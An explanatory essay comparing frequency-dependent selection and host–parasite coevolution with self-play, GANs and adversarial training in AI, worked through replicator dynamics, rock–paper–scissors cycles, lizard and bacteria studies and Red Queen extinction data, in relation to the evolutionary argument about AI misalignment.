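# Frequency-dependent selection and coevolution compared with self-play and adversarial training

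## What does it mean for evolution or AI training to have a moving target?

Frequency-dependent selection is natural selection in which a type's fitness depends on how common it and other types are. Coevolution is evolutionary change in which each party's adaptation alters the selection on the other. For example, hosts evolve defences, parasites evolve ways past them, and the hosts then need different defences. Under either process, a trait that helps its bearers at one time can harm them later, even if the climate and soil stay the same. Some AI training methods share this feature. A program that learns Go by playing against itself faces an opponent that improves as it does, and an image-generating network may train against a second network that is learning to detect its fakes. The comparison is relevant to a dispute in AI safety about how much we can learn from human evolution about the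 systems that AI training will produce.

### Fitness and the advantage of being rare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* defines natural selection as differential reproduction due to differences in fitness within a shared environment. For example, it occurs when plants that grow quickly shade their neighbours and so set more seed. If some plants set less seed only because they landed by chance on soil full of lead, that isn't natural selection, because the difference didn't come from the plants themselves. When offspring also tend to resemble their parents in the trait that mattered, the fitter type usually becomes more common over the generations.

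Fitness itself has several definitions. The simplest, absolute fitness, is the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect to leave over a full life cycle. Models of changing populations more often use relative fitness, which compares types with one another. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard formula for asexual reproduction. If $p_i(t)$ is the share of type $i$ in generation $t$, $w_i$ its relative fitness and $\bar{w}$ the average over the population, then the expected share in the next generation is

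$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t)\,\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

A type that starts at 10% of the population, with twice the fitness of everything else, rises to about 18% after one generation and 31% after two, and keeps rising until it makes up almost the whole population. This calculation assumes that fitness, $w_i$, is constant. Under frequency-dependent selection, $w_i$ depends on each type's current share of the population, so a type changes its own fitness as it spreads. The selection is negative when rarity is an advantage, and the type's spread then slows, stops or reverses.

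Parasites and their hosts are a familiar example of a moving target. Suppose that each strain of a parasite can infect only some types of host. The strain that infects the most common type has the most hosts available, so it multiplies. The common hosts then suffer more infection and leave fewer offspring, while a rare type that the strain infects poorly begins to spread. In time the rare type becomes the common one, and parasites that can infect it gain the advantage.

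A New Zealand freshwater snail and the flatworm that sterilises it behave much like this. Dybdahl and Lively, in *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, followed asexual clones of the snail in a natural population for five years. Changes in a clone's frequency correlated with changes in its infection the following year but showed no significant relation to infection in the same year. This delay is expected if the parasites need time to adapt. In the laboratory, clones that had been rare throughout the five years were also harder to infect than the common ones. The field correlations could have other causes, so Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, kept populations with and without the parasite for six generations. The genotype that was most common at the start declined only where the parasite was present,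 and it became more susceptible to the coevolving parasites during the experiment.

Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, points out that a rare defence may succeed because parasites have not yet met it. Such a defence would succeed just as well if a large number of immigrants arrived carrying it, so its advantage comes from novelty rather than rarity. Biologists who want to know what maintains genetic diversity need to distinguish the two. The difference matters less for the question of a moving target, because in both cases the best defence depends on what the parasites can currently overcome.

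In biology, Red Queen dynamics are continual evolution driven by the evolution of other organisms, without lasting gain in relative fitness. The name comes from Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises it as the view that conflict between living things is a more important cause of selection than the physical environment. The rival Court Jester hypothesis holds that physical changes, such as changes in climate, play the larger part in large-scale evolution. Coevolution can take the form of an arms race, in which each side's improvement selects for a counter-improvement in the other. For example, stronger poison in a prey animal favours predators with stronger resistance.

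### How an AI system trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss function, which takes the network's output and returns a number that is higher the worse the output is. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter and moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with parameters $\theta$, loss $L$ and step size $\eta$,

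$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

and the computer repeats the step many thousands of times or more. If the task is to label photographs, and the photographs, the correct labels and the loss function all stay the same, then $L$ is one unchanging surface and training is a descent on it.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which nobody can supply the correct answer at each step. The learner, or agent, takes actions, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward may come from the rules of a game, a program that checks an answer, or another network.

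Five further methods bring in something that can change while the learner is learning.

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so every improvement in the agent also reaches its opponents, either at once or after a delay.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real data, so what counts as a good sample depends on what the discriminator can detect at the time.

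Population-based training runs many models at once, replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and varies the copies' settings, such as the step size. A model survives only if it ranks well among the others, so a score that is good enough early on may be too low later.

A reward model is a network that learns from (often human) judgements of outputs and then scores another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Developers can train it once and keep it fixed, or retrain it on new judgements as the other model's outputs change.

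In adversarial training, a model is trained on inputs that a human or automated attacker has chosen to make it fail. Automated red-teaming is one source of these inputs. One model searches for prompts or images that make another misbehave, and developers measure the failures or train the second model to avoid them.

Learners that adapt to one another can create an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges in which each side's progress gives the other a new problem. They can also end up cycling through the same strategies, as when rock–paper–scissors players keep switching to whatever beats the last throw and nobody gets better at the game.

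### The argument from evolution and a reply

Many people who worry about AI misalignment, the possibility that AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend, reason from human evolution. Natural selection consistently favoured whatever led human ancestors to reproduce. It produced people with drives such as hunger, sexual desire and affection for children, which they pursue for their own sake rather than as a means to reproduce. These drives led to descendants in ancestral conditions, but people with access to contraception can now satisfy some of them without having descendants. Training an AI system similarly selects for a high score. It may produce a system with drives that happened to go with a high score during training, but which does not aim at the score or at what the developers meant it to measure.

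One reply, the fixed-loss disanalogy, holds that evolution never had a constant target, because selection favoured different and sometimes opposite traits as climates, parasites and competitors changed. AI training, on this view, optimises one constant loss. For example, a developer who wants a network to recognise pictures rewards it for recognising pictures from beginning to end. If so, we would expect an erratic process like evolution to produce a loose fit between human motives and reproduction, but this gives little reason to expect a similarly loose fit from a steady process like AI training. Alignment researchers disagree about how far the reply would weaken the argument even if both of its premises were true.

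Whether evolution has a moving target and AI training a fixed one depends on what "target" means. This contrast uses the word for the traits that do well at a given time in evolution, but for the scoring rule in AI training. A fair comparison has to use the same meaning for both.

### Scoring rule and effective objective

A scoring rule, such as the rules of Go, turns outcomes into reward, loss or a win. The effective objective is what the scoring rule favours given the current opponents, data or grader. One can stay the same while the other changes.

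Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, express this in a compact form, though not in these words. They write a two-player game as a function $\phi(v, w)$ of two agents, positive when $v$ beats $w$ and negative when it loses. The function never changes. Hold the opponent $w$ fixed, however, and the game becomes a function of $v$ alone,

$$\phi_w(v) = \phi(v, w)$$

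which is an objective that $v$ can train on. Each opponent supplies its own. Against an opponent that always plays rock, $\phi_w$ is highest for paper; against one that always plays scissors, it is highest for rock.

A new opponent does not always change which agent does best. Balduzzi and colleagues describe transitive games, where the result is the difference between two ratings: $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$. Replacing the opponent $w$ shifts every agent's result by the same amount, so the agent that does best against one opponent does best against all of them. Opponents can therefore keep improving without changing which skills are worth having.

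Most games, including chess, lie somewhere between the two extremes. Checkmate has won the game for centuries, but the best opening depends on the opponent. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, note that some moves are weak only if the opponent finds the single good reply. Such a move can be the better choice against a player who has not prepared that reply or is short of time, and a rare move is useful for the same reason that a rare defence is useful to a snail. Each move also has some objective strength against correct play, which deep analysis can estimate and which does not change with the opponent.

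Lappo and colleagues looked for such effects in about 3.4 million games played by high-level players from 1971 to 2019. The mix of first moves barely changed over the period. Six moves into the Najdorf Sicilian, a popular line, several continuations are about equally strong. Some of these stayed in favour for decades, one fell out of use in recent years and another rose quickly. The statistics for certain moves fitted a tendency to avoid common choices, while those for others fitted imitation of successful moves or of leading players. These results are evidence about what players choose, but they do not directly show that rarer choices won more often, so they only partly support the comparison with parasites.

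Evolution's nearest equivalent to a scoring rule is that types which leave more surviving descendants become more common. The effective objective is whatever achieves this under current conditions, such as resistance to this year's parasite. Nobody wrote this rule down, and it is less definite than checkmate in chess. Smith and colleagues compare two measures of success for organisms that give birth at rate $b$ and die at rate $d$. Expected lifetime offspring is $b/d$, while the lineage's growth rate is $b - d$. With $b = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, expected offspring is 2 and the growth rate is 0.1. Doubling both rates leaves expected offspring at 2 but raises the growth rate to 0.2, so two types can tie on one measure and differ on the other. After a disaster kills much of a population, the type with the higher growth rate has the advantage because it fills the empty space sooner.

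### What moves the target

A nonstationary objective is an effective objective that changes during training. The term "non-stationary" is used more broadly in reinforcement learning. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for changes in the agent, its environment or their interaction that happen while the two are interacting. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies such changes by scope (which parts of the task change) and by driver (what causes the change).

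A moving target can mean a change in the environment or a change in the scoring rule, and the two are easy to confuse. In self-play, the opponent is part of the agent's environment. When the opponent improves, the same move leads to a different position, but a win still earns the same reward. When developers retrain a reward model, they change the scoring rule, so the same output can earn a different reward. Either kind of change can make a different behaviour the best one.

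The main distinction among the drivers of a moving target is between passive and active change. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines passive change as change that happens whatever the agent does, and active change as change that the agent may affect. Both are common in evolution. Soot from factories darkened the trees in parts of England, and birds then found pale peppered moths more easily than dark ones. This change was passive because the moths did not cause the soot. The snails, by contrast, help cause the change they face, because when a clone becomes common, parasites that specialise on it leave more offspring.

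Active change does not require a second party that evolves. Brisson describes how a strain of influenza declines once it has spread widely, because the people it infected are now immune. The strain's own spread has removed the conditions that favoured it. People acquired this immunity within their lifetimes, without any evolution in the human population.

In AI training, too, the target can move because of an outside change or because of the learner itself. A developer who replaces half of the training data midway moves the target from outside, much as soot did for peppered moths. In self-play, the learner moves the target as it learns. Chess players have faced both kinds of change. Their opponents prepare against popular moves, and computer engines, which came from outside the game's community of players, have refuted some moves that were once common. The source of the change affects how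 long an advantage can last. An adaptation to an outside change keeps its value until the next such change, but a learning rival can adapt in response.

Saying only that a process has a fixed or moving target leaves out most of what matters when comparing evolution with AI training. The scoring rule may stay constant while the opponents change, or the rule itself may change, and the cause may lie inside or outside the training process. A useful comparison therefore needs to specify what is fixed and what moves in each kind of training.

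## When does selection have no fixed quantity to maximise?

When each type's fitness is constant, natural selection raises the population's average fitness as the fittest type spreads. When fitness depends on who else is in the population, each type's fitness can change as the mix of types changes. Selection still increases some fixed quantity in some of these cases, but in others provably no such quantity exists. Evolutionary game theory, which models populations whose members gain or lose fitness by interacting with one another, offers a way to tell which cases are which.

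### The replicator equation

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey models of this kind and start from the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x\cdot Ax\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, and $x$ is the list of all the shares. $A$ is a table of payoffs, in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is what an individual of type $i$ gains from meeting one of type $j$. If individuals meet at random, $(Ax)_i$ is the average payoff to type $i$ and $x\cdot Ax$ is the average over the whole population, so the bracket is how much better or worse than average type $i$ does. The bracket is multiplied by $x_i$ because new members of a type come from its existing members, so an absent type stays absent.

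This is the continuous-time counterpart of the formula for $p_i(t+1)$ given earlier, except that fitness now depends on the shares. The model leaves out mutation and assumes an infinitely large population, so chance has no effect. The table $A$ corresponds to the scoring rule and never changes, while the payoffs $Ax$ correspond to the effective objective and change whenever the shares do.

### A population that circles for ever

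Suppose that the members of a population each play rock, paper or scissors for life, and that a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Half of them play rock, 30% play paper and 20% play scissors. A rock player loses to paper 30% of the time and beats scissors 20% of the time, so its average payoff is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. The same sum for the other types gives:

| Type | Share | Average payoff | Rate of change of share |
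|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

The mean payoff is 0 because every win is someone else's loss, so each strategy's share changes at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the strategy's payoff. Paper is spreading because rock is common. As paper spreads, scissors will start to do well, and then rock again.

The product of the three shares is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, which here are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. These add up to zero, as they would for any other shares, because each rock player adds as much to paper's payoff as it takes from scissors', and likewise for the other two types. The product therefore stays at 0.03 forever.

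This keeps the population on a closed loop. The population can never reach equal shares of one third, because their product would be about 0.037, and no type dies out, because the product would then be 0. Equal shares are the only mixture of all three types at which every rate of change is zero, so the population never stops changing. Paper, scissors and rock each become common in turn, and the population repeatedly returns to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

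If the shares of each type in a population change and then return to their starting values, selection cannot have been steadily increasing any fixed function of those shares. Such a function has the same value at the end of the cycle as at the start, so if it rose during one part of the cycle, it fell during another. This holds even though selection favours the better-performing types at every moment.

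The exact loop depends on wins and losses being equal in size. *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* gives the winner $g$ points for each point the loser gives up. The loop occurs at $g = 1$. If $g$ is greater than 1, the population spirals inwards to equal shares and stays there. If $g$ is less than 1, it spirals outwards, and one type after another comes close to taking over. The types beat each other in the same cycle in all three cases, so that cycle alone does not guarantee that the target will keep moving.

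Chance can end these cycles in finite populations. Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, simulated two types of host and two types of parasite, each parasite specialising on one host. Random births and deaths eventually eliminated one of the types, which stopped the cycle. This happened sooner in models where the population sizes could vary. The prediction of endless cycles therefore applies to infinite populations, although mutation can restart a cycle by bringing back a lost type.

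### Selection can lower mean fitness

Selection leaves the mean payoff at zero in rock–paper–scissors and reduces it in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A defector therefore does better than a cooperator against either kind of opponent.

In a population where 90% cooperate, cooperators average a payoff of 2.7 and defectors average 4.6, so the mean is 2.89. Defectors spread, and the mean falls to 2.25 when they make up half of the population. Eventually they replace the cooperators and average 1, compared with 3 in a population of only cooperators. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* applies the replicator equation to two separate players with the same payoffs, and the paths it plots also lead to mutual defection.

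In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher claimed in his fundamental theorem of natural selection that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, which is never negative. On the usual modern reading, which goes back to George Price's work in the 1970s, the theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that comes directly from selection altering gene frequencies, with the effects of those genes held constant. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the environment, which for a gene includes the other members of the population. On this reading, the theorem does not guarantee that selection cannot make a population less fit.

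The two parts can change mean fitness in opposite directions, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When 90% cooperate, replacing low scorers with high scorers raises the mean at a rate of 0.325, which equals the variance in fitness. But everyone then meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the mean at a rate of 0.530, so overall it falls at a rate of 0.205. In the rock–paper–scissors population above, the two rates are 0.04 and −0.04, so they cancel.

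Selection has a fixed direction in the prisoner's dilemma, but mean fitness is the wrong quantity to measure it by. Defection is the better strategy whatever the shares are, so the share of defectors rises steadily until it reaches 100%. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding the same number to everyone's payoff against a particular type has no effect on the replicator equation. If we take 5 points from anyone who meets a cooperator, cooperators get −2 from each other, and mean fitness rises from −2 to 1 as defectors take over, although the shares follow exactly the same path as before.

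### When a single landscape exists

A potential function is a fixed function of the population's state whose slope gives the direction of change. For the replicator equation, the slope must be calculated using a measure of distance that counts a given change in the frequency of a rare type as larger than the same change in a common one. Where a potential exists, selection climbs it by the steepest route, which resembles gradient descent on a fixed loss with the sign reversed.

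The clearest examples are what Hofbauer and Sigmund call partnership games, in which both players always receive the same payoff. Half of the mean payoff is then a potential, so selection raises mean fitness. In one such game, animals choose between two meeting places and get 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. If 60% go to the first place, those animals average 0.6 and the others average 0.4. The mean is 0.52, and it rises towards 1 as the whole population shifts to the first place. If 60% had gone to the second place instead, everyone would have ended up there. Fitness in this game depends entirely on frequency, but the mean-fitness landscape is fixed and has two peaks.

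Frequency dependence alone therefore does not rule out a fixed landscape. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the condition for such a landscape, or potential, to exist. When payoffs come from pairwise meetings, the payoffs around the triangle formed by any three types must add up to the same total in both directions. In rock–paper–scissors, the payoffs to rock against paper, paper against scissors and scissors against rock add up to −3, while the total in the other direction is +3, so no potential exists. With only two types, as in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no triangle to check and a potential always exists.

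Many zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, fail this test, but transitive ones, where the payoff is the difference between two players' ratings, pass it. Their totals are zero in both directions, and selection raises the population's mean rating until only the best type is left. The mean payoff stays at zero throughout, because everyone's opponents are improving at the same rate. A steady average score is therefore equally compatible with real progress and with cycling through the same types.

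### The same problem in gradient training

Gradient descent on a single loss is hill-climbing by construction. The guarantee disappears when two learners each follow their own gradient and each one's loss depends on the other's parameters. The simplest example has two players with one adjustable number each. The score is

$$f(x, y) = xy$$

and $x$ moves to make it smaller while $y$ moves to make it larger. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. With a step size of 0.1, each step takes $x$ to $x - 0.1y$ and $y$ to $y + 0.1x$. The squared distance from the solution after one step is

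$$(x - 0.1y)^2 + (y + 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

so it grows by a factor of 1.01 each time. After 100 steps the squared distance is about 2.70 times as large as at the start, and the distance itself is about 1.64 times as large. The players circle the solution about once every 63 steps and drift away from it as they go.

The function $f$ does not change, but for $x$ the score is a straight line whose slope is the current value of $y$. Because $x$ should decrease while $y$ is positive and increase while $y$ is negative, the direction of improvement for $x$ reverses twice in every circuit. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but the players still circle. At a step size of 0.01, ten times as many steps carry them just as far round, and their distance from the origin grows by only about 5%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, $x^2 + y^2$ stays constant and the players travel in a circle,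 much as the product of the shares stays constant in rock–paper–scissors.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, show how to separate this circling from ordinary descent in games with any number of players. They collect each player's gradient of its own loss and ask how these gradients change as each parameter changes. The answers form a matrix $M$, which splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

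$$M = S + R, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\mathsf T}), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^{\mathsf T})$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the game has a potential and the players are together descending one function, even if none of them was designed to. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the motion is purely rotational. There is then a quantity that stays constant under infinitely small steps, as energy does for a frictionless planet in orbit. In the game $xy$, the player $x$ has the gradient $y$, and the player $y$, whose loss is $-xy$, has the gradient $-x$. This gives

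$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has no symmetric part at all.

Opposed interests do not always lead to rotation here either. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a zero-sum game in which one player's loss is $x^2 + y^2$ and the other's is $-(x^2 + y^2)$. The first player moves $x$ towards zero, and the second moves $y$ away from zero. Since neither player's best direction depends on the other player, the game has a potential, $x^2 - y^2$. Rotation arises when a change in one player alters which way another should move, and the reverse effect is not the same.

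Most games have both parts, and then the outcome can depend on the step size. In one of the paper's experiments, two players had losses of $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 10xy$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - 10xy$, which combine a weak pull towards the solution with a strong rotation. Gradient descent converged very slowly at a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. This is because each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $(1-\eta)^2 + (10\eta)^2$, which is 0.990, 1.039 and 1.81 for the three step sizes.

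Balduzzi and colleagues also use the split to add a correction, built from $R$, that bends the players' path towards the solution. In the game $xy$ at a step size of 0.1, a full-strength correction changes the factor from 1.01 to 0.82, so the players spiral inwards. The same correction helped a small GAN to settle when ordinary gradient descent could not. It can also make a player take a step that increases its own loss. Developers may accept this because they want the pair to reach a stable point and do not mind which player's loss rises. Natural selection includes no such correction, so a rotational game between species keeps its rotation.

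Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that circling happens even under a wide family of good learning rules. In this family, each player favours the options that have earned the most so far, but a penalty stops it from switching abruptly to a single option. One choice of penalty yields the replicator equation, so the theorem covers a standard model of natural selection as well as several standard learning algorithms. In two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all of their options, such as rock–paper–scissors, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely many times.

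The proof is similar to the argument about the product of the shares. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find a quantity that stays constant, which keeps the paths within bounds. They also show that the dynamics preserve volume, so a cloud of nearby starting points can change shape but never shrink to a point. Poincaré proved that paths with these two properties must keep coming back.

Each player is still learning well by the usual standard, because its regret, the average amount by which it falls short of the best single strategy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. The players' average behaviour over time also approaches the equilibrium, even though their actual behaviour never settles. A developer who looked only at the averages could wrongly conclude that training had converged.

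The theorem has limits. In zero-sum games whose equilibria leave some options unused, players gradually abandon those options and then cycle among the rest. They can settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one option. The proof also assumes continuous time and a finite list of options, whereas neural networks are trained in discrete steps and have a very large number of parameters. It shows that competent learners can cycle forever, but not how often large networks do.

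### Cycling in lizards and bacteria

Biologists have found the rock–paper–scissors pattern in living populations. The best-known case is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males come in three throat colours. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow males hold no territory, look like receptive females, and mate secretly in other males' territories.

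In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, Sinervo and Lively (1996) followed these lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California. They marked the adults, mapped their home ranges from daily counts, and recorded 62 to 127 males a year from 1991. They estimated a male's fitness from the number of females living only within his range, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped those of several males.

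Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992 and yellow in 1993–94, and by 1995 blue was common again. The effects of neighbours fitted this order. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females a blue male had exclusive access to by 0.11 on average, and increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. In 1995, orange males lost a share of 0.55 females for each yellow neighbour. Blue males gained from having yellow neighbours, completing the cycle. Throat colour was highly heritable, so differences in mating success could change the mix of colours in the next generation.

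The neighbour effects are the more persuasive part of this evidence because they show who gains from whom. The frequencies made only one circuit in six years at one site, which is too few to tell a lasting cycle from a spiral that would have died away. No colour had a clear advantage in 1992 or 1993, and access to females is an indirect measure of offspring. UC Santa Cruz later reported a second lizard species whose orange, white and yellow males play a very similar game, which supports the general pattern. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the genetic basis of the side-blotched lizard's colours, which biologists had earlier attributed to three variants of a single gene.

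*Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (Kerr, Riley and colleagues, 2002) describes a controlled test with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes colicin, a toxin that kills a second, sensitive strain. A third strain resists the toxin and outgrows the producer, because making colicin slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance also slows growth.

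The team grew the three strains together in shaken flasks, where any cell could encounter any other, and on plates, where cells interacted only with their neighbours. All three strains persisted on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks, the producer quickly eliminated the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. With the sensitive strain gone, no remaining strain could outgrow the resistant one, so the cycle stopped partway through its first turn. Whether selection kept favouring a different strain over time therefore depended on the spatial arrangement as well as on which strain beat which.

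In both cases the types stayed the same and only their frequencies changed. In *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017) simulated three strains that could also evolve. Each strain lived on its own nutrient and released by-products that slowed the growth of the next strain in a ring. Mutants within a strain competed for its nutrient, and the growth traits that won depended on how strongly the neighbouring strain inhibited them. When the inhibition responded sharply to the neighbour's growth traits, the winning traits in all three strains kept changing, while the number of cells in each strain fluctuated around a steady level. When it responded weakly, all three strains settled on fixed traits.

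## Do rivals or the physical environment shift the pressures on species?

Rival lizards can change one another's chances of surviving and reproducing within a few generations, and so can rival bacteria. Climates and coastlines also change over millions of years, and palaeontologists disagree about whether these physical changes or other organisms do more to direct evolution. Most of their evidence comes from when groups of fossil species appeared and died out.

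### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, introduced the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a pattern in how long groups of organisms survive. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the geological lifespans of 25,000 groups to plot the share that had survived to each age. He used a logarithmic scale, on which a constant risk of extinction gives a straight line, and most of the lines were roughly straight. He later restated the result in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*: within almost every ecologically uniform set of groups, the risk of extinction was constant apart from chance variation, although it differed from one set to another.

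If the risk per million years is $\delta$, then out of $N_0$ genera the number expected to survive for $t$ million years is

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-\delta t}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, about 37% of new genera last 10 million years. A genus that has already lasted 20 million years has the same chance of lasting another 10 million.

This is surprising if natural selection makes organisms better at surviving, because old groups have had longer to adapt and should be safer than new ones. Van Valen proposed that their rivals had been adapting too. He treated evolution as a zero-sum game in which species divide a roughly constant supply of energy. When one species becomes better at getting energy, the others have less and must adapt or decline. A group can therefore adapt for 20 million years without becoming any safer. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Van Valen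 wrote that he was not yet comfortable with the idea but had found no evidence against it.

In *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, Van Valen later argued that counting offspring has serious disadvantages as a measure of fitness. He thought a better measure was "expansive energy", roughly the energy a population has available for growth and reproduction.

But a constant risk of extinction does not show what causes the extinctions. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, notes that the same straight line describes mechanical breakdowns, the lengths of phone calls and the decay of unstable isotopes. Van Valen's lines would also be straight if floods and volcanic eruptions killed off groups at random, regardless of age.

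### Objections to the law and to the zero-sum premise

The pattern has exceptions. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, cite studies of foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms whose shells have an excellent fossil record over the last 65 million years. Many genera that arose just after a mass extinction were short-lived, so their risk of extinction was highest when they were young and rose again as the survivors aged. Risk also depends on how an animal lives. Large mammals, especially large top predators, have tended to die out sooner than others. *Decline in extinction rates* adds that the average rate of extinction appears to have fallen over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years.

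Žliobaitė's results for mammals are more favourable to Van Valen. Earlier tests had used genera or families, but she repeated the test with species, using a global database of fossil mammals. The six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates, all gave nearly straight lines. A straight line was the best fit in 16 of the 19 orders that had enough fossils, although the fit was weak in one of them.

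She then tested whether species that had spread further were more likely to keep spreading, and found that they mostly were not. In the larger orders, a species with a range 10 km wide was as likely to reach 11 km as one with a range of 1,000 km was to reach 1,001 km. This fits the Red Queen hypothesis, in which no species gains a lasting advantage. But in Žliobaitė's earlier models, competition produced such patterns whether or not the environment changed, so we cannot tell from them how much the environment contributed.

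Hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives, may be an exception. Older hominin species seemed more likely to die out, and widespread ones seemed more likely to spread further. But there is little data, and Žliobaitė warns that researchers may have divided hominin fossils into too many species.

The zero-sum premise is harder to defend than the law, because two competitors can both gain when the supply of resources is growing. Vermeij and Roopnarine argue that this supply has grown over the history of life. For example, the concentration of phosphate in seawater, which limits how much marine life can grow, rose nearly sevenfold between the early and late Phanerozoic. Organisms caused some of the growth in supply. Land plants and their fungi made rocks weather about 100 times faster, which released minerals into soil and sea.

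Vermeij and Roopnarine also doubt that rivals cause many extinctions. Introduced species have wiped out native ones on islands and in lakes, but rarely on continents or in the oceans, where native species usually survive in places the newcomer cannot reach or exploit. They still agree with Van Valen that most of the adaptive challenges organisms face come from other organisms. A rival can change which traits do best in a species without driving it to extinction.

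### Perpetual evolution or stasis

Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith asked in 1984 what would happen without the zero-sum assumption. They used lag load, the distance between a species' present traits and the best traits for its current surroundings. A species with a larger lag evolves faster, and as it evolves, it changes the surroundings of other species and can increase their lags.

A simplified version shows why the outcome can go either way. Suppose that every species has the same lag $L$ and removes a fraction $k$ of it in each period. Each unit of progress by its rivals adds $\beta$ units to its lag, and physical change adds a further $E$ units:

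$$L_{t+1} = L_t - kL_t + \beta kL_t + E$$

With $k = 0.1$, four cases turn out as follows:

| Effect of rivals, $\beta$ | Physical change, $E$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | The lag shrinks by 5% each period and evolution dies away |
| 1 | 0 | The lag stays constant and evolution continues at a steady rate |
| 1.2 | 0 | The lag grows by 2% each period and every species falls further behind |
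| 0.5 | 1 | The lag approaches 20 and each species evolves 2 units per period |

The case $\beta = 1$ corresponds to Van Valen's zero-sum game, because each species' progress sets its rivals back by exactly as much as that species gains. In the last case, rivals cannot keep evolution going by themselves, but they double the effect of physical change. Each species evolves 2 units per period, one in response to the environment and one in response to its rivals. In Stenseth and Maynard Smith's full model, the number of species could also change. In a constant physical environment, species in this model could either keep evolving forever or stop changing (stasis), depending on how they affected one another.

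In AI training, a new dataset works like $E$. Self-play works through $\beta$, so if the agent stops improving, its opponents soon do too.

The results of lag-load models also depend on what is assumed about the best traits. Vermeij and Roopnarine explain that Stenseth and Maynard Smith placed the best traits at an extreme that species approach but never reach. In 1987 Michael Rosenzweig and colleagues instead treated them as a compromise between competing needs. For example, a thicker shell protects a snail better but takes more resources to build, so beyond some thickness the extra protection isn't worth the extra resources. A species can reach such a compromise, and it then stops adapting until something from outside disturbs the whole system.

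Adding species can also stop the process. Vermeij and Roopnarine modelled three species, each with one trait that could increase or decrease. A change in one species' trait pushed each of the other two traits in either the same or the opposite direction. With six such effects and two possible directions for each, there were 64 possible games. All three species kept changing in a constant direction in only three of them. In eight more, the species that changed first ended up in stasis while the other two kept evolving. In the remaining 53, every species' trait either stayed the same or fluctuated with no net change.

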